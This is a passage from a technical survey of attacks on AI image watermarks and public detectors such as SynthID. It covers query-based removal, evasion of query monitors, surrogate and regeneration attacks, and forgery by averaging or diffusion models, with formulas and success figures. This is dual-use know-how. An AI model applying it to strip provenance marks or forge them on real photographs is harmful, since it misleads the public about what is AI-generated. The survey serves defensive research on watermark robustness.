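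| Queries spent on the direction | cos *θ* | PSNR of the finished removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 28 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 38 dB |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 47 dB |
| None, attacker has the gradient | 1 | 54 dB |

Even an estimate nearly perpendicular to the true direction removes the watermark, so more queries improve the quality of the attacked image rather than the chance of success. The figures are only a guide, because real attacks spread their queries over many rounds and use some for binary searches, and real boundaries curve. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) chose CGBA, a recent refinement of the search, as the most efficient attack using only yes-or-no answers against detectors that are roughly linear near a given image.

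### Why attackers search the low frequencies

The formula depends on *n*/*B*, so an attacker can also improve the estimate by searching fewer dimensions. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and describing the waves takes as many numbers as there are pixels. For a 1024 × 1024 picture, that is about a million numbers per colour channel. An attacker who uses only the lowest 1.25% of the frequencies has to search about 13,000 of them.

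With 1,000 queries, the cosine for one channel is about 0.025 over all frequencies. If the detector responds only to the lowest 1.25% of frequencies, the cosine over those is about 0.22, and the finished picture gains about 19 dB.

Searching only the lowest 1.25% of frequencies helps the attacker only if the detector responds more strongly to coarse patterns. If the detector were equally sensitive to all frequencies, that range would contain only 1.25% of the gradient's squared length, and missing the rest would almost exactly cancel the gain in precision. Many learned detectors probably do respond more strongly to coarse patterns, because their training includes blur and JPEG compression. These edits destroy fine detail first, so a watermark has to be in coarser patterns to survive them. Training against ordinary edits may therefore reduce the number of queries an attack needs.

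### WEvade with queries

WEvade-B-Q, the query version of Jiang and colleagues' attack, is based on HopSkipJump. The attacker sees only the detector's answer, "AI-generated" or "non-AI-generated". Gong says the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, and that the attack moves the picture closer to the marked original while keeping every intermediate version undetected. It uses a fixed number of queries for each picture.

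Because the picture evades detection from the start, the success rate is a poor measure of such an attack. A more useful measure is how much the picture has changed when the attacker runs out of queries. Jiang and colleagues found that a moderate number of queries was enough to keep the changes small, even against detectors trained on attacked pictures, and they conclude that this training is not a sufficient defence.

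Unlike the version that uses the weights, WEvade-B-Q does worse against a lower threshold, because it stops at the detector's boundary and has to change the image more to reach it. However, a lower threshold also causes more false positives, so a provider that allows only one in a million can't lower it much.

The team also tested WEvade-B-Q on 100 pictures with the watermark that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, used at the time. Before the attack, the decoder read the payload from every picture without error. With the threshold at 66% of the bits, for a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the attack evaded detection with much smaller changes than JPEG compression needed. However, JPEG at a quality setting of about 80 reduced bit accuracy to about 50%. This older, handcrafted watermark was fragile, so the result is weak evidence of how many queries an attack on a system such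 as SynthID would need.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of queries can become large, because each picture needs its own, but add that an attacker may care about only a few pictures. Someone who wants to pass off one fake photograph in an election can put a great deal of effort into removing its watermark, but repeating that effort for a million generated pictures would be impractical.

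### A score or a yes or no

Providers often withhold the numerical score to hinder attackers. *Blacklight* (2020), another defence paper, notes that the number of queries can depend greatly on how much a model reveals. For the direction estimate alone, though, withholding the score has a modest effect. With exact scores, *B* random patterns give a cosine of √(*B*/*n*), or 0.062 in the example with 1,000 queries, compared with 0.049 for yes-or-no answers. An attacker at the boundary can make up the difference with about 57% more queries.

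The score is more useful in the rest of the attack. An attacker who can see it doesn't need a damaged starting picture or a binary search. They can start from the undamaged marked picture, keep each change that lowers the score, and stop once it falls below the threshold. This also avoids working at a distant point on the boundary, where the best direction may differ from the one near the original. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) adapts one attack of each type to video. Its Square Attack combines the detector's scores for individual frames, while its Triangle Attack sees only labels and treats the whole clip as one large image.

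Hiding the score is worthwhile because it barely affects honest users, but it can't be the main defence. Cryptographers have gone further and designed zero-knowledge detectors, which prove that their one-bit answer is right without revealing anything else. But Tondi and colleagues observe that the Blind Newton attack needs only that bit.

### Forgery needs a genuine watermark to start from

An attacker can forge a watermark by running the same search from the other side of the boundary, but the starting picture is harder to find. To remove a watermark, an attacker can damage the picture until the detector answers no. Damage almost never turns a no into a yes, because the provider has set the threshold so that perhaps one unmarked picture in a million passes. If the detector doesn't return a score, the attacker also can't tell which of the failed pictures came closest to passing.

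The practical solution is to start from a picture that the provider marked, which anyone with an account at the image generator can get. The attacker blends it with the photograph they want falsely detected as watermarked, and searches for the blend that contains the least of the marked picture but still passes the detector. If the photograph scores zero and the threshold is half the marked picture's score, a linear detector needs an even blend. That blend looks like a double exposure and would fool nobody, so the attacker has to use the remaining queries to fade out the marked picture while keeping the watermark.

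With unlimited queries, forgery against a linear detector ends with the smallest possible change to the image, just as removal does. With few queries, forgery probably gives worse images than removal because it starts from an image further from the one being attacked. Published measurements are scarce. Tondi and colleagues report that Blind Newton can forge watermarks but give no figures, and VideoMarkBench includes forgery attacks that use the detector's scores and others that use its labels. Removal was easy in the WEvade tests, but those attacks could start from a nearby image, so the results don't show how hard forgery is.

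### Query limits

Limiting how many queries each account can make forces an attacker to spend more time or use more accounts. Suppose a service allows each account 50 queries a day. An attack that needs 5,000 queries would take 100 days with one account, or one day with 100 accounts. The full sensitivity attack on the linear detector, which needs 262,000 queries, would take more than 14 years with one account.

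Such a limit protects well against bulk removal, since cleaning 10,000 pictures at 5,000 queries each would take a million account-days. It protects a single picture much less if the attacker is willing to wait a few months or pay for some extra accounts. This matches Gowal and colleagues' aim for SynthID, which is to make attacks too expensive at scale rather than impossible.

*Position*, the paper on 3D watermarks, recommends a stricter arrangement in which the verification portal is closed to the public and authenticated users get a limited number of queries. Companies that must offer a public tool under California's law can't do this. Query limits also don't stop someone with a stolen newsroom account, because the European code exempts newsroom accounts from them.

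### Abstention and random answers

A provider can also blur the boundary, for example by having the detector answer "unsure" for pictures with scores close to the threshold. This creates two boundaries, one between yes and unsure and another between unsure and no, and the attacker can search for the second in the usual way. Removing the watermark then requires a larger change to the picture, enough to cross the unsure zone, but the number of queries hardly changes. Honest users also get fewer definite answers, since edited pictures often score in the unsure zone.

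Google's portal reports uncertain cases as negative. According to Rijo, "Watermark not detected" means that the system found no confident signal. For an attacker, the portal is therefore a yes-or-no detector with a fairly high threshold, and an attack only has to lower the detector's confidence below that threshold.

A service can also answer at random near the threshold. If it is right only 60% of the time there, the wrong answers cancel four-fifths of the useful signal in the attacker's sum of patterns, and the same precision takes 25 times as many queries. An attack of 5,000 queries would then need up to 125,000. Tondi and colleagues say attackers can easily average out such randomness. That is reasonable for a player at home, which an attacker can query without limit, but a factor of 25 would be a real obstacle on a service that counts queries.

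The attacker has an easier way around this, however. Nobody has to look at the test pictures, so their random patterns can be made much stronger, enough to push the score past the unreliable zone on either side, where the detector's answers are dependable again. A wider zone would counter this, but more honest users would then get random answers.

Researchers have also tried to give the boundary a fractal shape, so jagged that its slope at one point does not help predict its slope at the next. Tondi and colleagues report that attackers can follow the smooth envelope around the jagged edge. They add that complicated boundaries usually make detection less accurate and are hard to implement.

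### Watching for suspicious series of queries

Query limits and vague answers apply to every user. A smart oracle is instead designed to detect an attack in progress, so that the provider can block the user or switch to a different detection rule. The provider has an advantage because its server computes a score for every query, even if it never returns that score to the user.

One sign of an attack is a series of pictures that score right at the threshold, where ordinary pictures seldom land. A binary search can also be spotted because all its blends lie on a straight line between two pictures. Tondi and colleagues cite simulations in which a monitor looked for such lines. With 20,000 numbers describing each picture, three queries were enough to detect the attack, with about a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of missing it and a false alarm rate of about 10⁻²⁰.

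These probabilities come from a model in which honest users' pictures are statistically independent. Real users upload crops, screenshots and re-saved copies of the same viral photograph, sometimes by the thousand, so false alarms on a public service would surely be far more common than the model predicts. A straight line of blends should still look unusual, though.

An attacker can hide the search queries among ordinary pictures, which Tondi and colleagues call dummies. A monitor that looked for the attack by checking every subset of a batch of 50 queries would need more than 892 years at a million small calculations a second. Tondi and colleagues instead test the batch as a whole. Fifty unrelated pictures span 50 independent directions. If a batch instead has 40 dummies and 10 blends of the same two pictures, it spans only about 42, because every blend is a combination of those two. The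 monitor can measure this shortfall from the correlations between the queries, without knowing which ones belong to the attack.

The same calculation applies to an attacker who shares the service with honest users, because other people's uploads act as dummy queries. Using more accounts doesn't help against a monitor that pools queries from all accounts. The attacker has to spread out the search so that related queries rarely fall into the same batch. Tondi and colleagues describe the trade-off between the time the attack takes, the risk of being caught, and the damage to the final image.

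*Blacklight* looks for similar queries instead of straight lines, because nearly all queries in an attack are small variations on one picture. The Boundary attack was the hardest to detect. It starts from a picture of the class the attacker wants to reach, much as a forger starts from a marked picture. *Blacklight* still detected it after fewer than 40 queries on average. That test used image classifiers, and a watermark service would again have to distinguish attacks from many people checking the same viral picture.

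The longer the provider keeps records of queries, the more slowly the attacker must send them. Google keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. Suppose a monitor keeps records for one day and reacts to the fortieth related query. An attacker can avoid triggering it by sending 39 a day, so 2,000 queries take 52 days, however many accounts the attacker owns. Keeping records for a year would stop an attack at that pace, but it would also mean storing a record of what people checked, which is awkward for a tool meant for journalists with confidential pictures.

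Another possible defense is to filter individual queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested a filter that learns what ordinary pictures look like and treats anything too different as an attack. On 50 pictures, a moderately strict filter left the attacker with visibly worse pictures that still carried a detectable watermark. With a looser filter, the attack succeeded again and kept the quality high. With too strict a filter, the attack settled on the filter's own boundary instead of the detector's.

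All these monitors miss an attack that does its searching on a substitute for the detector. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck trained a small neural network to imitate the Broken Arrows detector, using 13,050 marked pictures and as many unmarked ones, all 128 × 128 pixels. The network correctly classified only 87% of the pictures in one test set and 75% in the other. They then used its gradient to alter marked pictures until the real detector, which they queried only to check the result, no longer found the mark.

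The attack removed the watermark from all 225 pictures chosen from each test set, at an average of 38.8 dB for one set and 35.6 dB for the other. A plain noise filter also removed every watermark, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the attack's strength, but the filter did more damage to the pictures in the two examples that Quiring and Rieck show. The source of the training pictures is a problem for monitoring, because if an AI company marks everything its generator produces, an attacker can collect thousands of marked pictures without querying the detector. The pictures must all carry the same watermark key, which they do if the company never changes it.

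### What outsiders have found about SynthID

The published outside tests of SynthID have mostly used its detector to score attacks, not to guide them. *MarkNull* (2026), which proposes its own removal method, ran three earlier attacks on SynthID pictures and then checked the results with Google's verification procedure in the Gemini chatbot. The attack labeled VA never succeeded, while DA and CtrlRegen+ succeeded on every picture. *MarkNull* calls this a "catastrophic failure" and blames the practice of adding the watermark after the picture is finished. The two successful attacks seem to have reduced image quality, since MarkNull's quality score was 4.07 after VA but 3.66 and 3.29 after the other two.

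The two perfect success rates are strong evidence that SynthID can be removed, but a chatbot is an imprecise way to test for the watermark. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini checks for Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, as well as SynthID. If a tester leaves the metadata in place, Gemini could give a positive answer based only on the metadata.

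Gemini can also recognise Google's pictures by their appearance. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), researchers removed the visible logo from Gemini-generated faces and neutralised SynthID, but Gemini still identified all of the faces as AI-generated. The paper attributes this to flaws in the pictures, which the neutralising step had probably amplified. Both effects would make an attack look weaker than it is. They could have contributed to the zero in MarkNull's results, but they can't explain the two successes.

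In April 2026 a developer who uses the name Aloshdenny published a tool and claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. The project shows a coloured pattern in a black picture and identifies it as the watermark, much as Tarhini and colleagues exposed the mark of Watermark Anything on plain grey. In a news report republished as techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, the writer, who had not tried the tool, was sceptical and saw no sign that unskilled users could download it and add or remove Google's watermark at will. Google also disputed the claim.

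Aloshdenny conceded that the tool could at best "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up", not delete the watermark. That is enough for a picture to pass today's check, because the detector then reports no watermark. But Google could later train a better detector to find what remains in pictures already in circulation. The evidence that the tool works is mainly its maker's word, and is much weaker than MarkNull's evidence for removal. Neither source shows Google's detector accepting a forged SynthID watermark.

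Google warns in the portal's documentation, as Rijo reports, that heavy modification can degrade the watermark signal and that the detector can in very rare cases flag unwatermarked content. It advises users to collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding. The portal gives researchers a cleaner test than the chatbot did because it checks only for SynthID, but its daily limits and ban on automated checking make it hard to measure, within the rules, how many queries an attack would need.

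## Removal without any access to the detector

Attackers can remove many watermarks without running the detector. Publishing a detector therefore increases the harm from removal only to the extent that it helps attackers succeed more often, damage the picture less or use fewer resources. Judging that increase requires knowing how well attackers do with only marked pictures and a computer.

Attackers without access to the detector don't get far with ordinary editing. In *DEMARK*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried brightness and contrast changes, blur, noise and compression on eight research watermarks, at strengths that badly degraded the pictures. The detectors still found about 77% of the marks, because developers train them on edits of this kind. Attackers do better if they build a substitute for the detector, have a generative model redraw the picture, or put a second watermark on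 top of the first.

### Surrogates that only recognise a watermark

The simplest surrogate for the detector is a classifier. The attacker collects marked pictures from the provider's generator and unmarked ones from elsewhere, then trains a network to tell them apart. The attacker uses the network's gradient to find a small change that makes it classify a marked picture as unmarked, hoping the change will also work on the real detector. Quiring and Rieck's imitation of the Broken Arrows detector was a surrogate of this type. WAVES, a 2024 benchmark of attacks on image watermarks, also includes attacks on surrogate classifiers.

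*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested HiDDeN, a learned watermark from 2018, against several removal attacks that don't require access to the detector. Most never evaded the detector. One variant succeeded on 10% of the images when the payload was short, but it requires the target's own embedder.

A likely reason for these failures is that a classifier can use any difference between the two sets of pictures, including differences in style unrelated to the payload. When it does, an attack that follows its gradient changes a cue that the real decoder ignores.

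### Surrogates that are complete watermarking systems

An attacker can instead train a surrogate embedder and decoder together, as a provider would, and attack that decoder. Jiang, Zhang and Gong tried this with a single surrogate, but their attack failed in tests by Hu and colleagues, who therefore trained up to 100 surrogates and looked for one change to an image that fools them all.

The attacker first needs pictures to train the surrogates. The team used 10,000 from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, while the target systems had been trained on Stable Diffusion or Midjourney pictures. The attacker trains each surrogate on its own random sample of the DALL-E 2 pictures, so that the surrogates differ. In the main tests, every surrogate was a HiDDeN system with a 30-bit payload and a plain convolutional network as its decoder.

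The attacker then runs the marked picture through every surrogate decoder. The picture has no watermark from any surrogate, but each decoder still outputs 30 bits. The attacker flips these bits to get *w*ᵢ, the string that surrogate *i* should output after the attack. If the attack changes the output of many independently trained decoders, it will probably change the target's output too.

To combine the surrogates, the attack looks for a single change *δ* that minimises the average error

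(1/*m*) · [ℓ(*S*₁(*x* + *δ*), *w*₁) + … + ℓ(*S*ₘ(*x* + *δ*), *w*ₘ)],

where *m* is the number of surrogates, *S*ᵢ is the decoder of surrogate *i*, and ℓ is the mean squared difference between its output and the flipped string. The gradient steps and the projection are the same as for an attacker who has the weights. The team also tried computing a separate change for each surrogate and then taking the mean or median of them all. That failed, apparently because averaging finished patterns destroys them.

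The attack stops once the surrogates match their flipped strings closely enough on average. If it continued until every bit had flipped, the target might also flip nearly all of its bits, and a double-tail detector would flag the image. Stopping early also lets the easiest bits flip first. With random strings instead of flipped ones, the attack needed more surrogates and larger changes.

The table gives results at four settings against a double-tail detector whose false positive rate is at most one in 10,000. ResNet is a deeper type of network than the surrogates.

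| Target decoder | Target payload | Surrogates | Largest change to any pixel, on average | Pictures that evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 30 bits | 40 | 23 grey levels | 100% |
| ResNet | 30 bits | 40 | 20 grey levels | 85% |
| ResNet | 30 bits | 60 | 36 grey levels | 100% |
| ResNet | 64 bits | 100 | 38 grey levels | 85% |

With 100 surrogates, more than 85% of pictures evaded every HiDDeN target in the main tests. Structural similarity to the marked original stayed above 0.92, and ordinary edits had to change pictures far more to evade detection as often. Still, the attack made changes of 20 to 40 levels somewhere in the picture, much larger than an attacker with the weights needs. After one-time training of the surrogates, the attack took about three minutes per picture on one graphics processor.

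### What the theoretical bound assumes

Hu and colleagues also derived limits on how well the target decoder can read each bit after the attack. Let *β* be the probability that it read the bit correctly before, and *p* the probability that the attack flips its reading, given what the surrogates now output. Then

max(*β* − *p*, 0) ≤ P(bit correct after the attack) ≤ 1 − |*p* + *β* − 1|.

For *β* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.5, the bit is correct with probability between 0.49 and 0.51. If the average over all bits falls between the two thresholds of a double-tail detector, the image should evade it.

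For a decoder that was accurate to begin with, these limits are nearly equal, so the outcome depends on *p*. The team calculates *p* by starting with *e*, the overall rate at which the target's bit flips, and multiplying by one factor per surrogate. If the target flips with probability *c* when a given surrogate flips, that surrogate's factor is *c*/*e*. With *e* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.51, each flipped surrogate's factor is only 1.02, but 35 of them double *p* from 0.5 to 1.

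Multiplying the factors is valid only under strong assumptions. One is that each bit of the target depends only on the bit in the same position in each surrogate. Separately trained systems order their bits arbitrarily, so it's hard to see why this would hold. For bits beyond the length of the surrogates' payload, the theorem gives only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability.

The derivation also assumes that the surrogates flip independently, both overall and given the target's reading. These two conditions can't both hold exactly if more than one surrogate carries information about the target. Two surrogates that each tend to flip when the target does, and have no other connection, will tend to flip together. Both conditions can nearly hold if each surrogate's link to the target is weak, and the team's statistical tests on 100 random pairs of surrogates found approximate independence.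 In the example, though, a thirty-sixth surrogate would push *p* above 1, so the formula caps it at 1.

The measured bit accuracies mostly fell within the predicted limits. However, the team estimated *e*, *c* and *β* by running the target decoder on 1,000 pictures, which an attacker without access can't do. The bound therefore explains the results after the fact, but doesn't let the attacker check in advance whether a picture will pass.

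### When the surrogates don't resemble the target

Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking*, argue that this attacker knows more than the threat model allows. In the main tests, the surrogates and the target were all HiDDeN systems that handled pictures of the same size and were trained against the same kinds of noise. Wu and Chandrasekaran used up to 50 of the original HiDDeN surrogates to attack three other learned watermarks, StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS. At most 21.1% of pictures evaded detection, whereas 99.8% had done so when the target was a HiDDeN system.

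The attack failed against MBRS even though the target had been retrained on the surrogates' images and at the same image size. The target's different design was apparently enough to stop the attack from transferring.

Hu and colleagues had reported success across designs. With 50 HiDDeN and 50 StegaStamp surrogates, their attack got over 77% of pictures past each of five targets. But as Wu and Chandrasekaran point out, every target was closely related to the surrogates. Two were HiDDeN and StegaStamp themselves, two were versions of them that take a median over noisy copies of the picture, and the fifth, Stable Signature, uses HiDDeN to learn its watermark. Hu's team also succeeded against an unrelated target, the handcrafted watermark once used by Stable Diffusion. But moderate JPEG compression also removes that watermark, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

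The two papers are compatible. Hu's results suggest that a provider using a known design gains little by hiding the weights, payload and training pictures. Wu and Chandrasekaran's results suggest that an unknown design protects against this attack, and Hu's team concedes that the attack's effect on an entirely new method is unclear. Neither paper tested a large, mixed set of surrogates against a strong learned watermark from outside the set. An attacker who can build surrogates from a provider's own published components is in a better position than either paper assumes.

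Wu and Chandrasekaran also found that a single surrogate can replace the hundred if it resembles the target. Their attack, which uses no gradients, decodes the watermarked image with the surrogate, flips the bits, and embeds the flipped string in the image with the surrogate's own embedder. Against a matching HiDDeN target, all 1,000 test images evaded detection. The whole batch took less than half a second, compared with 42 minutes for the optimised attack with 50 surrogates.

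The optimised attack damaged the images less than the quick one. It averaged 0.018 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference (lower is better), compared with 0.077 for the quick attack. The quick attack failed when the target had a different design.

### Redrawing the picture

Regeneration avoids the problem of resemblance because it ignores how the watermark works. The attacker runs the picture through a generative model trained on ordinary images, which outputs a similar picture without reproducing every faint detail. One version simply encodes and rebuilds the picture with an autoencoder. Another, diffusion purification, first mixes in random noise:

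*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · noise,

where *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker chooses a stronger attack. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, then cleans up the result. A third version adds the noise to the compressed form of the picture instead.

The noise alone wouldn't remove the watermark, because its effects on a detector's score mostly cancel out. The watermark disappears when the model redraws the picture, because the model was trained to produce realistic photographs, which doesn't require restoring the mark. By the same reasoning, a watermark in strong, coarse patterns can survive, because the model redraws those patterns as part of the scene.

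Removing watermarks this way reduces image fidelity. In Song and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder's images had an average PSNR of 29.7 dB and the diffusion model's only 21.7 dB, a change of about 21 grey levels. The diffusion model reproduced people especially poorly. It also left every VINE-R watermark detectable, while the autoencoder left every PIMoG watermark detectable.

The success of regeneration depends on how much image damage the tester allows. Wu and Chandrasekaran report that diffusion purification evaded HiDDeN's detector on 69% of pictures at the weakest setting, 97% at the next and 100% above that, while LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, rose from 0.08 to 0.12 and then 0.16. Hu and colleagues held average structural similarity to 0.9 and found that the same method seldom worked.

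PSNR may overstate the loss of image quality for some attackers. Someone who wants a convincing fake doesn't need every detail to stay where it was in the original. The diffusion model scored best of all the attacks Song and colleagues compared on FID, which measures how closely one set of images resembles another overall. An attacker stealing a particular artwork has more reason to care about PSNR.

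Regeneration has also worked on a commercial system, SynthID. The regeneration attack CtrlRegen+ was one of two attacks that removed the watermark from every picture in the *MarkNull* tests.

Two attacks from 2026 try to do less damage to the image. *Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) redraws only part of the picture. One network picks out the pixels that probably matter most to a watermark, and a generator trained on unmarked images fills them in one at a time. The team reports stronger removal and better image quality than earlier attacks.

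DeMark, an attack by Song and colleagues, uses a small autoencoder trained from scratch on unmarked pictures. The training penalises the sum of the absolute values in the compressed form, which pushes most of them towards zero. The few remaining values must therefore encode the features that matter most to the picture's appearance. A faint watermark contributes little to that appearance, so most of it is lost when the network rebuilds the picture.

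DeMark lowered the detection rate from 100% to 32.9% on average over the eight watermarks, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Regeneration with the standard autoencoder left about 74% of marks detectable, and regeneration with the diffusion model left about 75%. DeMark took about half a second per picture and had an average PSNR of 28.5 dB, slightly below the autoencoder's.

Detection rates after DeMark varied widely between watermarks. Detectors still found 58% to 68% of TrustMark marks, depending on the photo collection, but only about a fifth of CIN marks. The ordinary autoencoder left under 7% of CIN marks detectable. Retraining the Stable Signature detector on 500 attacked pictures raised its detection rate only from 25% to 32%.

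### Marking the picture a second time

Wu and Chandrasekaran's quick attack amounts to putting another watermark over the first. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein turned this into a general method in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), using the watermarks' real embedders. They reason that embedding and removal are nearly the same task, since both require finding an invisible change that moves a detector's score.

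Researchers applied six watermark embedders to images that already carried one of eight watermarks. For most watermarks that a provider adds to finished images, reapplying the same embedder with a different payload damaged the original watermark most. Two of the eight, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, are embedded while the model generates the image, so an attacker can't apply them afterwards. ZoDiac, which works on finished images, removed both.

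An attacker may not know which watermark a picture has, so the team trained a classifier to identify it. Trained on 500 examples of each watermark and 500 unmarked pictures, the classifier was right 95% of the time on new pictures from the same collection and 88% of the time on ordinary photographs from another. It mistook a third of the unmarked photographs for marked ones, but the only harm to the attacker is some needless damage to those photographs. The classifier can't recognise watermarks it wasn't trained on.

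The table shows how many marks the original detectors still found in the photographs, at a false positive rate of 1%, when the classifier chose the second watermark.

| Original watermark | After a second watermark | After one diffusion redraw | After an autoencoder | After four diffusion redraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 8% | 31% | 3% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 26% | 93% | 11% |
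| StegaStamp | 22% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| ZoDiac | 46% | 98% | 99% | 86% |
| Watermark Anything | 86% | 35% | 1% | 27% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Bulychev and colleagues limited the redrawing attacks, except for the four diffusion redraws, to settings that damaged the pictures no more than a second watermark did. The comparison therefore shows which attack works best for a given loss of quality, and stronger redrawing would have removed more.

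The high figures for Watermark Anything and RoSteALS depend on the lenient false positive rate. Adding a second watermark cut their bit accuracy to 71% and 75%. A provider that counts matching bits and tolerates one false positive in a million needs 94% of Watermark Anything's 32 bits to match, so it would miss most of those pictures. For a 100-bit payload, 74% must match, so an average RoSteALS picture would be right at the threshold. In both cases, too many bits are wrong for anyone to recover the original message.

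The attack has two limits that matter to a provider deciding what to publish. First, for most watermarks on finished pictures, the attacker must be able to run the provider's own embedder. Meta, Adobe and Microsoft have released theirs, but a provider could publish a detector and keep its embedder private. Second, adding another mark of the same kind replaces the payload but leaves the picture watermarked. This defeats a detector that checks for one particular string. If the detector computes a separate score for whether a watermark is present, as SynthID's does, a second mark from the same embedder would probably keep that score high.

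Researchers have attacked Stable Signature in so many ways that it gives an idea of what an attacker gains from having the detector's weights. LiBRA, which uses the weights, left 3% of the marks detectable at 38.0 dB. Without the weights, adding a second watermark left 4% and a harsh autoencoder left 1%, so the weights add almost nothing to the success rate. They do allow an attack to do less damage to the picture. DeMark, which doesn't use them, left 25% of the marks at 29.4 dB, a change two to three times as large as LiBRA's. The comparison is rough because these tests used different pictures and false positive rates.

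For Watermark Anything, too, redrawing already removes nearly every mark, so a public detector can't make removal much more likely. TrustMark and StegaStamp marks are harder to remove without access to the detector, so releasing their detectors could help attackers more.

### Working out where the signal lies

Developers advertise which edits their watermarks survive, and that information can help an attacker. In *WRATH*, Jiang (a different Jiang from the one behind WEvade), Hu and colleagues reason that a watermark must be in image features that stay the same under edits it survives and change under edits that destroy it.

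Their attack begins with a list of such edits. The team took one marked picture, applied 12 types of edit such as rotation, cropping and compression, and ran the detector on each result. If the mark disappeared at the mildest setting, they recorded that setting as destructive. If it survived the harshest, they recorded a medium setting as harmless. Otherwise, they used a binary search to find the setting at which the mark disappeared. This took fewer than 100 yes-or-no detector queries per watermark. As tested, the attack therefore uses the detector, though the team says the same information is often public.

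The attacker then generates 1,000 marked pictures, which cost about $14 on Amazon's Titan image generator. The attacker trains a network to summarise each picture so that the summary hardly changes under harmless edits but changes a lot under destructive ones. This requires the network to rely on the features that carry the watermark. To remove a mark, the attacker uses the network's gradient to edit the picture so that its summary moves away from its original value, with penalties for visible changes.

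The WRATH team attacked Amazon's watermark and six research systems, and removed the mark from more than half of the pictures for each system and from 95% in the best case. The pictures looked acceptable for five of the seven systems, but removing the StegaStamp and Gaussian Shading marks left visible flaws. The same network could also forge watermarks by moving the summaries of unmarked pictures towards those of marked ones. The share of unmarked pictures that passed as marked rose by 10.5 percentage points for Amazon and by 98.75 for Gaussian Shading.

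The attack relies on a watermark using much the same features in every picture. It failed against RivaGAN, which places its signal according to each picture's content. Varying the secret key also weakened the attack. When 100 pictures marked with Gaussian Shading carried more than 20 different keys, the network could no longer tell marked from unmarked pictures better than chance. Changing the payload made little difference for most systems. Newer schemes that use cryptography to make every mark look random avoid a common pattern, but in the team's tests a shift of a few pixels often erased the marks.

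WRATH also weakens the case for query limits. The yes-or-no attacks in the previous section need hundreds or thousands of queries for each picture, whereas WRATH needs fewer than 100 in total and can then process any number of pictures. On a service that allows 50 queries a day, one account could make them all in two days. A monitor that checks for similar uploads might flag a series of edits to one picture, but the attacker could probably avoid this by using a different picture for each type of edit.

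## Putting a watermark on an image that never had one

People trust a positive result more than a negative one, so a forged watermark can do more harm than a removed one. A public detector adds to that harm because thousands of people may check the image themselves and see "Watermark detected" before the provider has investigated. When only the provider can run the detector, someone falsely accused of using its generator can ask the provider to check other evidence, such as its logs.

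A public detector also lets forgers check whether a forged watermark passes. With most of the methods below, a stronger watermark does more visible damage to the image, so an attacker can try several strengths and publish the faintest version that the detector accepts. This takes only a handful of queries, too few for a daily limit to prevent. Dong, Shuai and colleagues (*WMCopier*, 2025) tested forgeries of Amazon's watermark because Amazon had a public detector. They left out Google's watermark because users couldn't run Google's detector at the time, but users have been able to since October 2026.

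An attacker with the detector's weights can forge a watermark by following the gradient. The methods in this section need only watermarked images, sometimes just one.

### Averaging many marked pictures

Some watermarks add nearly the same pattern to every picture. Yang, Ci and colleagues, in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, recover the pattern by averaging *n* marked pictures and subtracting the average of *n* unmarked ones:

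*ŵ* = (1/*n*) · [(sum of marked pictures) − (sum of unmarked pictures)].

The unmarked pictures can be any photographs from the internet. The content of the pictures varies and mostly averages out, while the fixed pattern remains. If a pixel's brightness varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, leftover content changes each pixel of *ŵ* by about 60 · √(2/100), or 8.5 levels, with 100 pictures of each kind, and by about 1.2 levels with 5,000 of each. If the attacker has the same pictures with and without the mark, the content cancels exactly.

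Adding *ŵ* to an image forges the watermark, and subtracting it removes the watermark. Yang and colleagues tested removal on 12 watermarking methods. It worked on those with a fixed pattern, such as RoSteALS and Tree-Ring, but detectors still read over 95% of the watermarks that adapt to each image, such as HiDDeN and Stable Signature.

Tree-Ring hides rings in the random noise from which an image generator starts. In a forgery test, its detector, set to a 1% false positive rate, accepted every forgery, even when the attacker had averaged only five marked pictures. With 500 pictures, the forgeries' scores overlapped with those of genuine marks, so a stricter threshold couldn't separate them.

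In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on four watermarks that are added to finished pictures, using 100 marked examples of each. The decoders read 100% of the forged bits correctly for CIN and 91% for MBRS, but only about 60% for TrustMark and Video Seal. The forged images had an average PSNR of 26 dB, a change of about 12 grey levels, which people would probably notice in a clear sky.

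### Learning what marked pictures look like

WMCopier uses a diffusion model instead of an average. The attacker collects 5,000 pictures from the provider's generator and trains the model to produce pictures like them. Because every training picture is watermarked, the model learns the watermark as part of what a normal picture looks like.

To forge the mark on a photograph, the attacker runs 40 of the diffusion process's 100 steps backwards, which turns the photograph partly into noise, and then runs them forwards again. As the model removes the noise, it adds the faint detail it has learned, including the watermark. Running all 100 steps backwards would badly distort the scene. Dong and colleagues found that the early steps are enough, because they destroy a watermark when run backwards and restore it when run forwards.

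The attacker then makes 100 small adjustments, each along the gradient of

log *p*(*x*) − *λ*‖*x* − *x*₀‖²,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to a picture among marked ones, *x*₀ is the original photograph, and *λ* sets how strongly the attack penalises differences from it.

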